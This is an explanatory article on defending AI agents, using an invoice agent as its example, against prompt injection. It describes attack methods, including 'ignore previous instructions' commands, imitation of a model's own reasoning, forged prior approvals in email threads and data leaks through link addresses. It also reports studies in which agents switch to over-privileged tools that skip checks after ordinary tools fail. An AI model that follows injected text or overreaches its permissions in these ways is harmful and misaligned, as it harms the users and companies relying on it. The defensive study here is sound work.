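The defender has to finish its task to earn its reward, so it can't win by refusing to work. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. Early in training it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, and the defender mistook the imitation for its own plan. This exploits the same role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. Adding defenders made it look for each one's particular weakness.

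OpenAI trained GPT-Red against defender models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training. For one set of tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and held back the stronger half. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so its customers benefit from it only through the models they buy.

### What GPT-Red's training achieved

OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a test of the attacker GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, which GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of them, while human testers succeeded in 13 percent. Some of that lead comes from being able to try drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could test its drafts.

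The announcement also reports that, on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News identifies as GPT-5.5. The most quoted figure is that Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. In those attacks someone types the hostile text into the conversation, and GPT-Red also supplied attacks for Sol's training, so the figure is weak evidence of how well an agent would resist hostile text in email it reads. For indirect attacks, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own average failure rate for Sol as 3.77 percent, about 75 times as high.

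| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% (Sol) |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | Below 10% (Sol); above 95% for GPT-5.1 |
| OpenAI's indirect tests, average | 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra), 2.94% (Luna) |
| Indirect attacks, datasets and domains held out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 tries (July) | 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra), 43.9% (Luna) |

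The last row is the least flattering and probably the most informative, because OpenAI did not write the attacks. On that benchmark, from Gray Swan, Anthropic found Sol hardly better than GPT-5.5, at 20.0 against 20.8 percent. The three GPT-5.6 models also rank in the opposite order from OpenAI's indirect tests, with Luna moving from best to worst.

This comparison understates the method's effect, because OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human-written attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, GPT-5.6 resisted every one. OpenAI scaled up the approach for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. Failures fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's own indirect tests and about threefold on Gray Swan's larger benchmark, where safeguards may account for part of the drop. Someone comparing models would do well to assume that an improvement measured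 with the developer's own attacker will be smaller against other attackers.

GPT-Red normally controls one tool response or a few files, and Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns. Most of GPT-5.6's training did not cover, for example, a fraudster who exchanges a few friendly emails with the invoice agent before attacking.

### Injection probes

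Probes scan each email, page or file that a tool returns. Anthropic's browsing classifiers scan for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and detecting one changes how Claude behaves next.

In July, Anthropic published results with and without probes, using Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table covers models using extended thinking, and each pair gives the figure without probes first.

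| Model | Coding: successful attempts | Coding: scenarios broken, of 40 | Computer use: successful attempts | Computer use: scenarios broken, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 |

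In coding, probes removed about 70 percent of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and nearly as large a share on Opus 5. But out of 10,000 attempts, they would have stopped about 490 successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and only about 40 on Opus 5. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without probes reduced successful attacks more than adding probes to Opus 4.8, so a company still running the older model should probably upgrade first.

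Probes helped less when the agent operated a screen. They lowered the success rate per attempt, but Shade still broke nearly as many scenarios as before, and one more for Opus 4.8. The probes would have done little to stop an attacker with 200 tries when a single success is enough to cause the loss, such as leaking a customer list.

For the coding test, Gray Swan reused attacks it had developed against earlier models, so Shade had not learned from Opus 5's own behaviour. The newer Shade did much better in September, so using the 0.18 percent figure as p in the formula for expected harm would be unwise.

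Better probes can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks even when the model stays the same. In Anthropic's browser tests in 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with no safeguards, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. Anthropic still described a rate of 1 percent as a "meaningful risk".

Probes have most trouble with attacks that contain no suspicious wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either falsely stated that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply or said only that an automated reply would be fine. They ran two of Meta's public detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails and measured how often each rated a randomly chosen email with the false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. The detectors scored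 0.43 and 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5. The test is hard because the email alone doesn't show what the user authorised. Anthropic's probes may do better, but they would also need that information.

### What robustness costs in usefulness

The side effect that developers worry about most is needless refusal, which a buyer who looks only at robustness scores can miss. Guo and colleagues measured it by leaving out the training tasks that penalise refusing harmless requests. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent. But the score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, showing that the model refused more harmless requests, and helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

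With those tasks included, most of the loss in ordinary performance disappeared. The retrained GPT-5 Mini did as well as before on science and mathematics questions, but its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent in chat comparisons, and a score for users' preferred style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI reported these numbers under the heading "No capability regressions", which slightly overstates the result. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that ordinary abilities were unaffected, and its tests for needless refusals suggested that the model's robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests. That is plausible, since self-play rewards defenders for finishing their work.

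Some training of this kind has worse results. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injections. They asked both to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious, using 4,300 injections written for an earlier contest. Neither model obeyed the injections, but the original flagged 89.8 percent of them and SecAlign only 54.6 percent. The training seems to have taught the model to ignore hostile text without mentioning it, so a company that counts on its agent to report attacks should test reporting separately from resistance. In another test, the user asked only for a summary, and the email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model sent a reply 54.0 percent of the time and SecAlign 88.2 percent.

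Different people supply the computing power for training and for probes. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, but it can use the resulting attacks for every customer. A probe has to examine each new piece of content, so it uses more computing power as the agent reads more.

False alarms also grow with volume. Suppose the invoice agent receives 10,000 emails, of which 10 are hostile, and a probe catches 7 of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Staff would have to deal with about 107 flagged emails, about 100 of them legitimate. That may be acceptable for invoices, where a day's delay does little harm, but it would be much worse for an agent that answers urgent customer requests. Anyone buying a probe should ask for its false-alarm rate on mail like their own.

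Adding more safeguards does not always help. Guo and colleagues tried several simple ones, including repeating the trusted instructions and having a second model rewrite the answer. Some of them made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust while slightly reducing its ability. On the retrained model, they added little robustness and reduced ability more, and a few reduced both. Against people who adapted their attacks, a monitor that checked each response for violations still cut the share of tasks they broke from 11.7 to 7.1 percent.

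### Why some attacks may always work

Suppliers change banks, and a genuine email about a new account can look exactly like a fraudulent one. In work published in May, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue from this kind of ambiguity that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate.

The argument starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what terms it may be shared. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by claiming an approval that nobody gave. The action would be right if the claim were true, so an agent that rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones.

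The proof compares a situation in which an action is appropriate with one that an attacker has faked to look identical to the agent. The agent has the same information in both, so it takes the action with the same probability, q, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever value of q training produces, so at least one of them is a half or more.

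This is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem does not prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and that verification can remove the ambiguity. If an employee calls the supplier on a number the company already had, the genuine request and the fake no longer look the same. They predict that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents gain autonomy, which seems likely.

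The theorem also does not show that the trade-off is expensive. Suppose that in a year the agent receives h hostile and g genuine requests that it cannot tell apart. Each successful attack costs L, and each genuine request that it blocks costs c. The expected cost is

**q·h·L + (1 − q)·g·c**

This cost is linear in q, so the cheapest policy is either always to act or never to act, and never acting is cheaper when hL is greater than gc. Suppose that in a year the company gets one fraudulent request to change bank details, which would cost $40,000, and 20 genuine ones, each needing a $50 phone call if the agent won't act. Blocking them all costs $1,000, while acting on them all costs $40,000. For routine meeting confirmations, where a mistake costs little and genuine requests arrive all day, accepting them may be better. The argument matters most where genuine requests are frequent, hard to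 check and similar to dangerous ones.

The theorem also does not establish how hard it is to find a convincing fake. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to make an email assistant, also running on Sonnet 4.6, send a message its user had not authorised. Emails written without feedback worked 0.67 percent of the time. With feedback from a judge and up to 15 rounds in each of three runs, the attacker succeeded in 96.7 percent of scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4 percent of cases. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower in the thread. The best emails also worked on other models, at rates of 63.3 percent for GPT-5.4, 89.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 92.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

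By that measure, attacks were very cheap to find in the spring of 2026, but the conditions favoured the attacker. It could read the assistant's instructions, which told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. Any email the assistant sent counted as a successful attack, even a harmless acknowledgement. Many models would presumably be more careful with a payment.

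But training can make at least some attacks take several times as many attempts to succeed, even if it never eliminates them. In the test by Guo and colleagues, people needed about 90 attempts for each task they broke with the original GPT-5 Mini, about 450 with the retrained model, and about 600 when the monitor was running as well. The tasks were simple, such as protecting a PIN, so the numbers don't carry over to invoices. OpenAI similarly expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved and tries to keep making it harder to exploit.

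It is less clear whether the cost of an attack has risen as much for plausible lies as for planted commands. Training a model to distrust commands in emails doesn't help it judge whether a supplier has changed banks. GPT-Red also beat a working vending-machine agent by posing as a trusted administrator, so false claims of authority work outside the laboratory. There seems to be no published test of forged approvals against GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 like the one on Sonnet 4.6. Until there is one, a company should assume that a patient attacker can find a convincing story cheaply. Its payment system should check any claim that would move money against records the attacker cannot edit.

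## Listing what an agent can reach and cutting it back

The invoice agent needs other limits besides a check on bank details. To find them, a team has to list what the agent can reach.

OpenAI's enterprise guide suggests looking for the maximum completed effect, which is the most serious result the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release can reach the payment system, but it can only complete a draft on its own.

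### Taking the inventory

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the data the agent can read, the actions it can take, the credentials it holds and the destinations it can send anything to.
2. Beside each entry, write the worst result the agent could complete before an independent check. Assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, so that the answer doesn't depend on how robust the model is.
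3. Remove whatever the task does not need.
4. Limit the rest with controls that hold whatever the model outputs.

A list of what an agent can reach usually includes more than its tools. For agents in ChatGPT's business products, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists attached files, memory, connected apps, Slack channels, schedules and files the agent has generated. What the agent can read also depends on the permissions in each connected system and on whose login it uses. If a finance director connects an agent with her own account, it may be able to read everything she can.

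Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, starts with untrusted content. If attackers can't plausibly write or alter anything the agent reads, Anthropic rates the agent-specific risk as near zero and advises moving quickly. That rating seems right for attacks, but it seems to underestimate the risk that the agent will overreach without any attacker involved.

Here is the inventory for the invoice agent:

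| Present access | Worst result it could complete alone | What the task needs | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole mailbox | Every email is available to leak | Invoices from registered suppliers | A mail rule copies only those invoices to a separate mailbox |
| Look up any purchase order | All prices and volumes are available to leak | Open orders | A read-only view of open orders |
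| Edit supplier records | An attacker's account replaces every supplier's | Nothing, if staff enter the rare change | Remove the tool |
| Make any payment | The bank account is empty | Paying a matched order into the account on file | The payment system requires an unpaid order and applies a daily cap |
| Email anyone | Emails and orders go to a stranger | Questions to staff about unclear invoices | The mail server accepts one internal address |

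After these cuts, an attacker who fully controlled the agent could still pay genuine suppliers too early, pay for goods that never arrived, or send staff misleading messages. The cuts cause the company some inconvenience because the agent can no longer write to suppliers and staff have to enter about 20 changes of bank details a year.

Tools need to be checked together as well as individually. Reading the mailbox harms no one outside until the agent can also send something out. OpenAI similarly warns that a command line can bypass narrower controls if the network is open. An approval step covers only the action it guards. If an agent summarises customer cases and a person approves each reply, the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way.

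For the fourth step, OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment threshold belongs in the payment system. An instruction to the agent not to pay more than $5,000 isn't a limit in this sense, and neither is a second model that reviews payments. OpenAI accepts the second model's review as advice, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

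How long a problem goes unnoticed matters as much as the size of the cap. Suppose the payment system allows $20,000 a day and someone reconciles the account every third day. The company could lose up to $60,000 before anyone noticed. Daily reconciliation would cut that to $20,000 without limiting the work the agent can do.

The list also goes out of date. An update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, so OpenAI recommends keeping new actions switched off until their owner has reviewed them.

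### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a quick test for the most dangerous combination of capabilities. The test is whether an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and has some way to send information out. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. In Willison's example, an email tells an assistant that its user wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted.

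The outside channel is easy to overlook because any web request can carry stolen data in its address, even one that only loads an image or opens a link the user clicks. Willison also points out that a vendor can close such a channel in its own product but can't protect users who combine tools from several sources. Many do this through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

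The trifecta covers only theft of data. An attacker who gets the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details does not need any secret to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers both kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
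- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something that persists, such as a record or a bank balance. A new session starts with a fresh context, which is the text the model works from. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should run only with human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

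Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. If the assistant has all three properties, a spam email could get it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The first two columns below show Meta's ways to prevent that.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What the user gives up | What can still go wrong |
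|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with all other mail | An attacker takes over a friend's account |
| B | It has no sensitive data, for example in a test environment | Nearly everything the assistant is for | Little of consequence |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | Speed, whenever it writes to someone new | A false summary misleads the user, or the user approves without reading |

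Removing C is probably the best choice for most people because the assistant can still read and summarise everything. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, similarly says the outside channel is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to cut. Cutting it still takes care, because a seemingly harmless permission can leave a channel open. He describes an office agent that could email its own user without approval. The user's mail program loaded images from outside addresses, and those addresses could carry data out.

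Meta allows an agent to exchange one property for another partway through a session. An agent might research on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch must be one-way because any hostile text the agent has read is still in its context. Some designs have the same goal but split the agent in two, so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot act.

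### Objections to the rule

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two as the best practical advice then available. He soon objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", even though an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers all sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

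With this reply the rule still holds, but its result depends on someone's judgement about which systems matter. A company might class its public help page as unimportant because the page holds no secrets. An agent that could edit the page might then publish a fraudster's phone number as the company's own.

An agent with B and C but no untrusted input can also do damage by mistake. Meta's example is a coding agent that has access to production systems and reads only material from trusted authors. It could delete the wrong database without being attacked. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. The rule reduces the attack term of expected harm, N·p·L, but can leave the overreach term, M·D, unchanged.

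A more practical complaint is that many useful agents need all three properties. The invoice agent has to read suppliers' emails, use the payment system and move money. Meta concedes that some uses people want will not easily fit the rule, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

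The rule is quick to apply because it treats each property as present or absent, but this means it doesn't account for partial cuts. The invoice agent still has all three properties after the inventory, but it can only pay existing orders into accounts already on file. A payment system that enforces these limits could reasonably count as the other means of validation that Meta allows. The rule seems most useful as a first screen. If an agent has two properties, the team still needs the inventory, and if it has all three, the team should look hardest at what the agent can complete on its own.

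### Allowlists, credentials, caps and sandboxes

A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may call. It removes the risk from tools the task never needed, such as the command line that Goel's test agent used when its job was to read and write files. It doesn't control what the agent does with the remaining tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not by default authorise each call. Under those defaults, an invoice agent with a payment tool on its list could pay anyone.

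*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels of least privilege. The first is restricting which tools the agent sees, and this is the only level an allowlist covers. A team can also restrict which tools the agent may use at the current step, which arguments it may pass (such as a recipient or an amount), how much data a tool returns to the model, and how much authority a helper agent inherits.

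Credentials can be limited to a short time and a specific purpose. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, giving an agent a job creates a token that records who asked for the job and why. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action. These stay outside the model's context, so hostile text can't persuade the model to reveal them. A credential that expires in ten minutes is of little use to a thief, but a subverted agent can still make a bad payment before it expires. A response plan needs to cover both stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials, because stopping the agent may not cancel a credential that another service already holds, and cancelling the credential doesn't stop work under way.

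A spending cap limits the size of a loss but doesn't check whether the spending is part of the task, so it would not have stopped the subscription renewal. A cap on each payment also does little if an attacker can split one large payment into many small ones, so the total needs a cap too. For coding agents, Willison recommends that any credentials the agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, to limit the loss if someone steals them.

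A sandboxed agent can still leak data because network rules usually check where data is going, not what it is or who will receive it. Willison describes agents that leaked files through permitted addresses. In one case, a permitted service accepted uploads to anyone's account, so hostile text gave the agent the attacker's login. In another, the agent could follow links on pages it had already opened, so the attacker's site offered links that the agent could follow to spell out private details one letter at a time.

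OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing requests to prevent attackers from sending stolen data out. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, says that the mode disables some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk.

A sandbox doesn't limit tools that act outside it. An agent in a sealed container can still empty a bank account if it has a payment tool.

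### Policies written for each task

Fixed permissions have to be broad enough for every job an agent might do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each task, such as carrying out the chores in an email, its own policy, which is a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The policy blocks anything its rules don't allow.

1. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a language model writes a policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for Alice's email.
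2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account name and posting. These widen the policy, so they need approval.
3. The agent finds the account name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. This takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

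The instruction might also fool the model that writes the policies. To guard against that, Progent compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect without approval only when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, makes this comparison, so the set of permitted calls can shrink between approvals but cannot grow.

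Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agent completed about as much of its ordinary work as before. With a coarser defence, in which a model picked a list of tools before the task began, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed less of its work, because the defence could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

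These results are limited evidence about the solver. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed widening to represent a careless user, so the solver stopped nothing. The first policy, without later updates, cut the rate to 2.5 percent, so most of the benefit came from a model working out what a request needed before it had seen any hostile text. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates widened a policy, which suggests that review would be a modest burden on tasks like these.

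The gain also depends on the model. Attacks on an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. Out of 100 attacks, the policies prevented about 39 successes on GPT-4o but only about 6 on Claude Sonnet 4. As the formula for expected harm predicts, restricting what an agent can do helps less when the agent is already harder to subvert. The gain on this benchmark would presumably be smaller still with the most robust models of late 2026.

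No policy of this kind can stop some attacks. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. The user asked for a hotel booking, so no rule about permitted calls would catch them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives another example, attacks that change only what the agent tells its user. It also notes that people make errors when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may loosen a policy during an update. The solver can detect the loosening, but someone must then read the request and refuse it.

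MiniScope, another system, works with OAuth scopes, the named permissions that services such as email providers grant to outside software. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses the fact that some scopes contain others. A scope to read and send mail contains one to read mail, so the narrower scope is better if it is enough. But for many pairs, such as reading every message and sending a single message, neither scope contains the other. MiniScope handles these cases by assigning weights to permissions and searching for the combination with the lowest total weight. The "least" privilege it finds therefore depends partly on the weights someone chose.

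Any of these systems can block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials, the burden on users and delay, as well as attacks prevented. The invoice team could replay a normal month of invoices under its new limits and count the payments the system wrongly refused.

### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Leaving an unnecessary tool in place would matter less if agents never used it. In June 2026, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues) tested whether 11 models would use tools with more power than they needed. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered six tools, any of which could do the job. Three were ordinary, and three had wider powers, such as writing directly to a database and skipping its checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service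 being down for maintenance, but a second call would have worked.

The main measure was how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for the small open model Qwen3-8B, 9.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agents often turned to high-privilege tools because other tools returned errors. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one tool failure in 13, and after two in 35. In one scenario, an agent built on Qwen3-4B was enrolling a student when the usual service returned an error. The agent then enrolled the student with an administrator's tool that skipped every check.

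General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. When Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Instructing models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, though less so after failures. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The model first studied worked examples, then practised with rewards for finishing with ordinary tools and penalties for switching to more powerful ones too early. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0 percent, with little change in tests of general ability.

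The headline rates understate the problem because they leave out agents that try each ordinary tool once and then use a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October and counted those cases too. Kimi K2.5 switched early in only 18.0 percent of scenarios but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3 percent.

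They also tested two simple remedies. One was the same least-privilege instruction, and the other was a label on each tool giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10.

| Model and outcome | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B: used a high-privilege tool | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B: finished without one | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
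| GPT-5.2: used a high-privilege tool | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2: finished without one | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: used a high-privilege tool | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: finished without one | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the switch until the agent had tried every ordinary tool. The instruction did more, probably because it tells the agent to retry. This safety measure also raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished. Claude's scores were low because it was cautious. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

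These rates don't measure how often agents overreach in practice, since every scenario was designed to encourage overreach and newer models may behave better. But even with both remedies, Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool in 39 percent of scenarios. Removing the tool would reduce that to zero for any model. The invoice team should add the instruction, which takes almost no effort, but should still not give the agent direct access to the supplier database as a backup.

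### A coding agent that can propose a fix but not merge it

OpenAI's guide works through an example in which a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which proposes a change for others to review. It may not merge the change into the main code or put it into production.

Suppose the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test. If the agent obeys, the repository's rules block the unsafe change. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the proposal goes no further until the review. Most software teams already review changes before merging them, so this limit makes the agent only slightly less useful.

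The merge rule doesn't stop the agent from leaking private code, which it can read and could send out over an open network connection. Running tests also means running code that the agent may have just changed. The test machine therefore needs a sandbox with no production credentials and few permitted addresses. OpenAI's version includes controls on outgoing traffic.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that sets such limits for each job. It fixes the limit on the agent's access before the agent has seen any text from the repository, so a hostile comment in the code cannot raise it. A check then runs before each tool call and can block it. If the agent hands work to a helper agent, the helper's access must stay within the same limit.

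### A vending machine with a minimum price of 50 cents

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in small businesses, supplied OpenAI's office with a vending machine run by an agent. OpenAI used it as a realistic target for its attacking model, GPT-Red, which had a description of the system and a simulated copy of the agent to practise on. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the minimum the system allowed. It got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50. It also cancelled another customer's order.

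The agent had legitimate reasons to set prices, order stock and cancel orders, so a tool allowlist would have stopped none of this. The loss depended on the limits within each tool. If an item cost the business c, the minimum price is f, and n items sell before anyone notices, the most it can lose through mispricing is

**n·(c − f)**

If an item cost the business $100, a minimum price of $0.50 still allows a loss of $99.50, so the limit prevented almost nothing even though it held. A minimum of 80 percent of what the business paid would have reduced the possible loss to $20 an item and still let the agent offer ordinary discounts. A limit on stock, or on daily sales of any one item, would reduce n, the number of items sold.

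The other two goals need different limits. A cap on the value of new orders, or a list of approved products, would address the $100 purchase. Price rules don't affect the cancelled order, but the ordering system could require proof that a cancellation request came from the customer who placed the order, and check that proof without relying on the agent. GPT-Red would then not have been able to cancel anyone else's order, even if it had completely fooled the agent.

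## Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent's actions

The invoice agent still reads suppliers' emails and makes payments after its access is cut back. Several designs let such an agent keep its tools but restrict how the text it reads can influence their use. Most build on a 2023 proposal.

### One model reads and another acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, so hostile text that takes it over can't make it send or delete anything. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

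Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1 and passes only that name to the privileged model, which has the tools but never receives the email's text. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize $VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2.

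The quarantined model may return a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can check the answer against the list. Willison later described a related design for finding this month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only yes or no, so a hostile file can cause a wrong answer but can't pass on an instruction.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and awkward to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A hostile summary could also trick the user, for example into pasting encoded private data into the attacker's website.

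Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) relays their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to send the document to whatever address the quarantined model finds. But an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the planned tool call sends the document to the wrong person.

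### How CaMeL works

DeepMind's CaMeL system deals with this by recording where each value came from and checking a rule before each tool call. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay this week's invoices that match an open purchase order.

1. The privileged model sees the request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the emails, extracts an order number and an amount from each, and looks up the order. If the amounts match, it pays the account on file.
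2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At the extraction step it gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return data in a set form, such as a number.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels. DeepMind calls these labels capabilities, though unlike Hardy's tokens they attach to pieces of data.
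4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's rule, a small function that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call. The payment rule could require that the bank account come from the company's own supplier records. If the check fails, the system can block the call or ask the clerk.

The fraudulent email about a new bank account reaches only the quarantined model, which may well treat the account as genuine. But the program has no step that edits supplier records, and the quarantined model can't add one. If the privileged model had mistakenly written a program that takes the account number from the invoice, the attacker's number would reach the payment call still labeled as coming from email, and the rule would block the call.

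The order number comes from an email, so everything the program looks up with that number also depends on an email. A rule against any such influence would block every payment. The team needs a rule that lets an email select the order but requires the account and the amount to come from company records. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, treats principled ways of relaxing labels as an open problem and reports that tracking data in this way slows agents down substantially.

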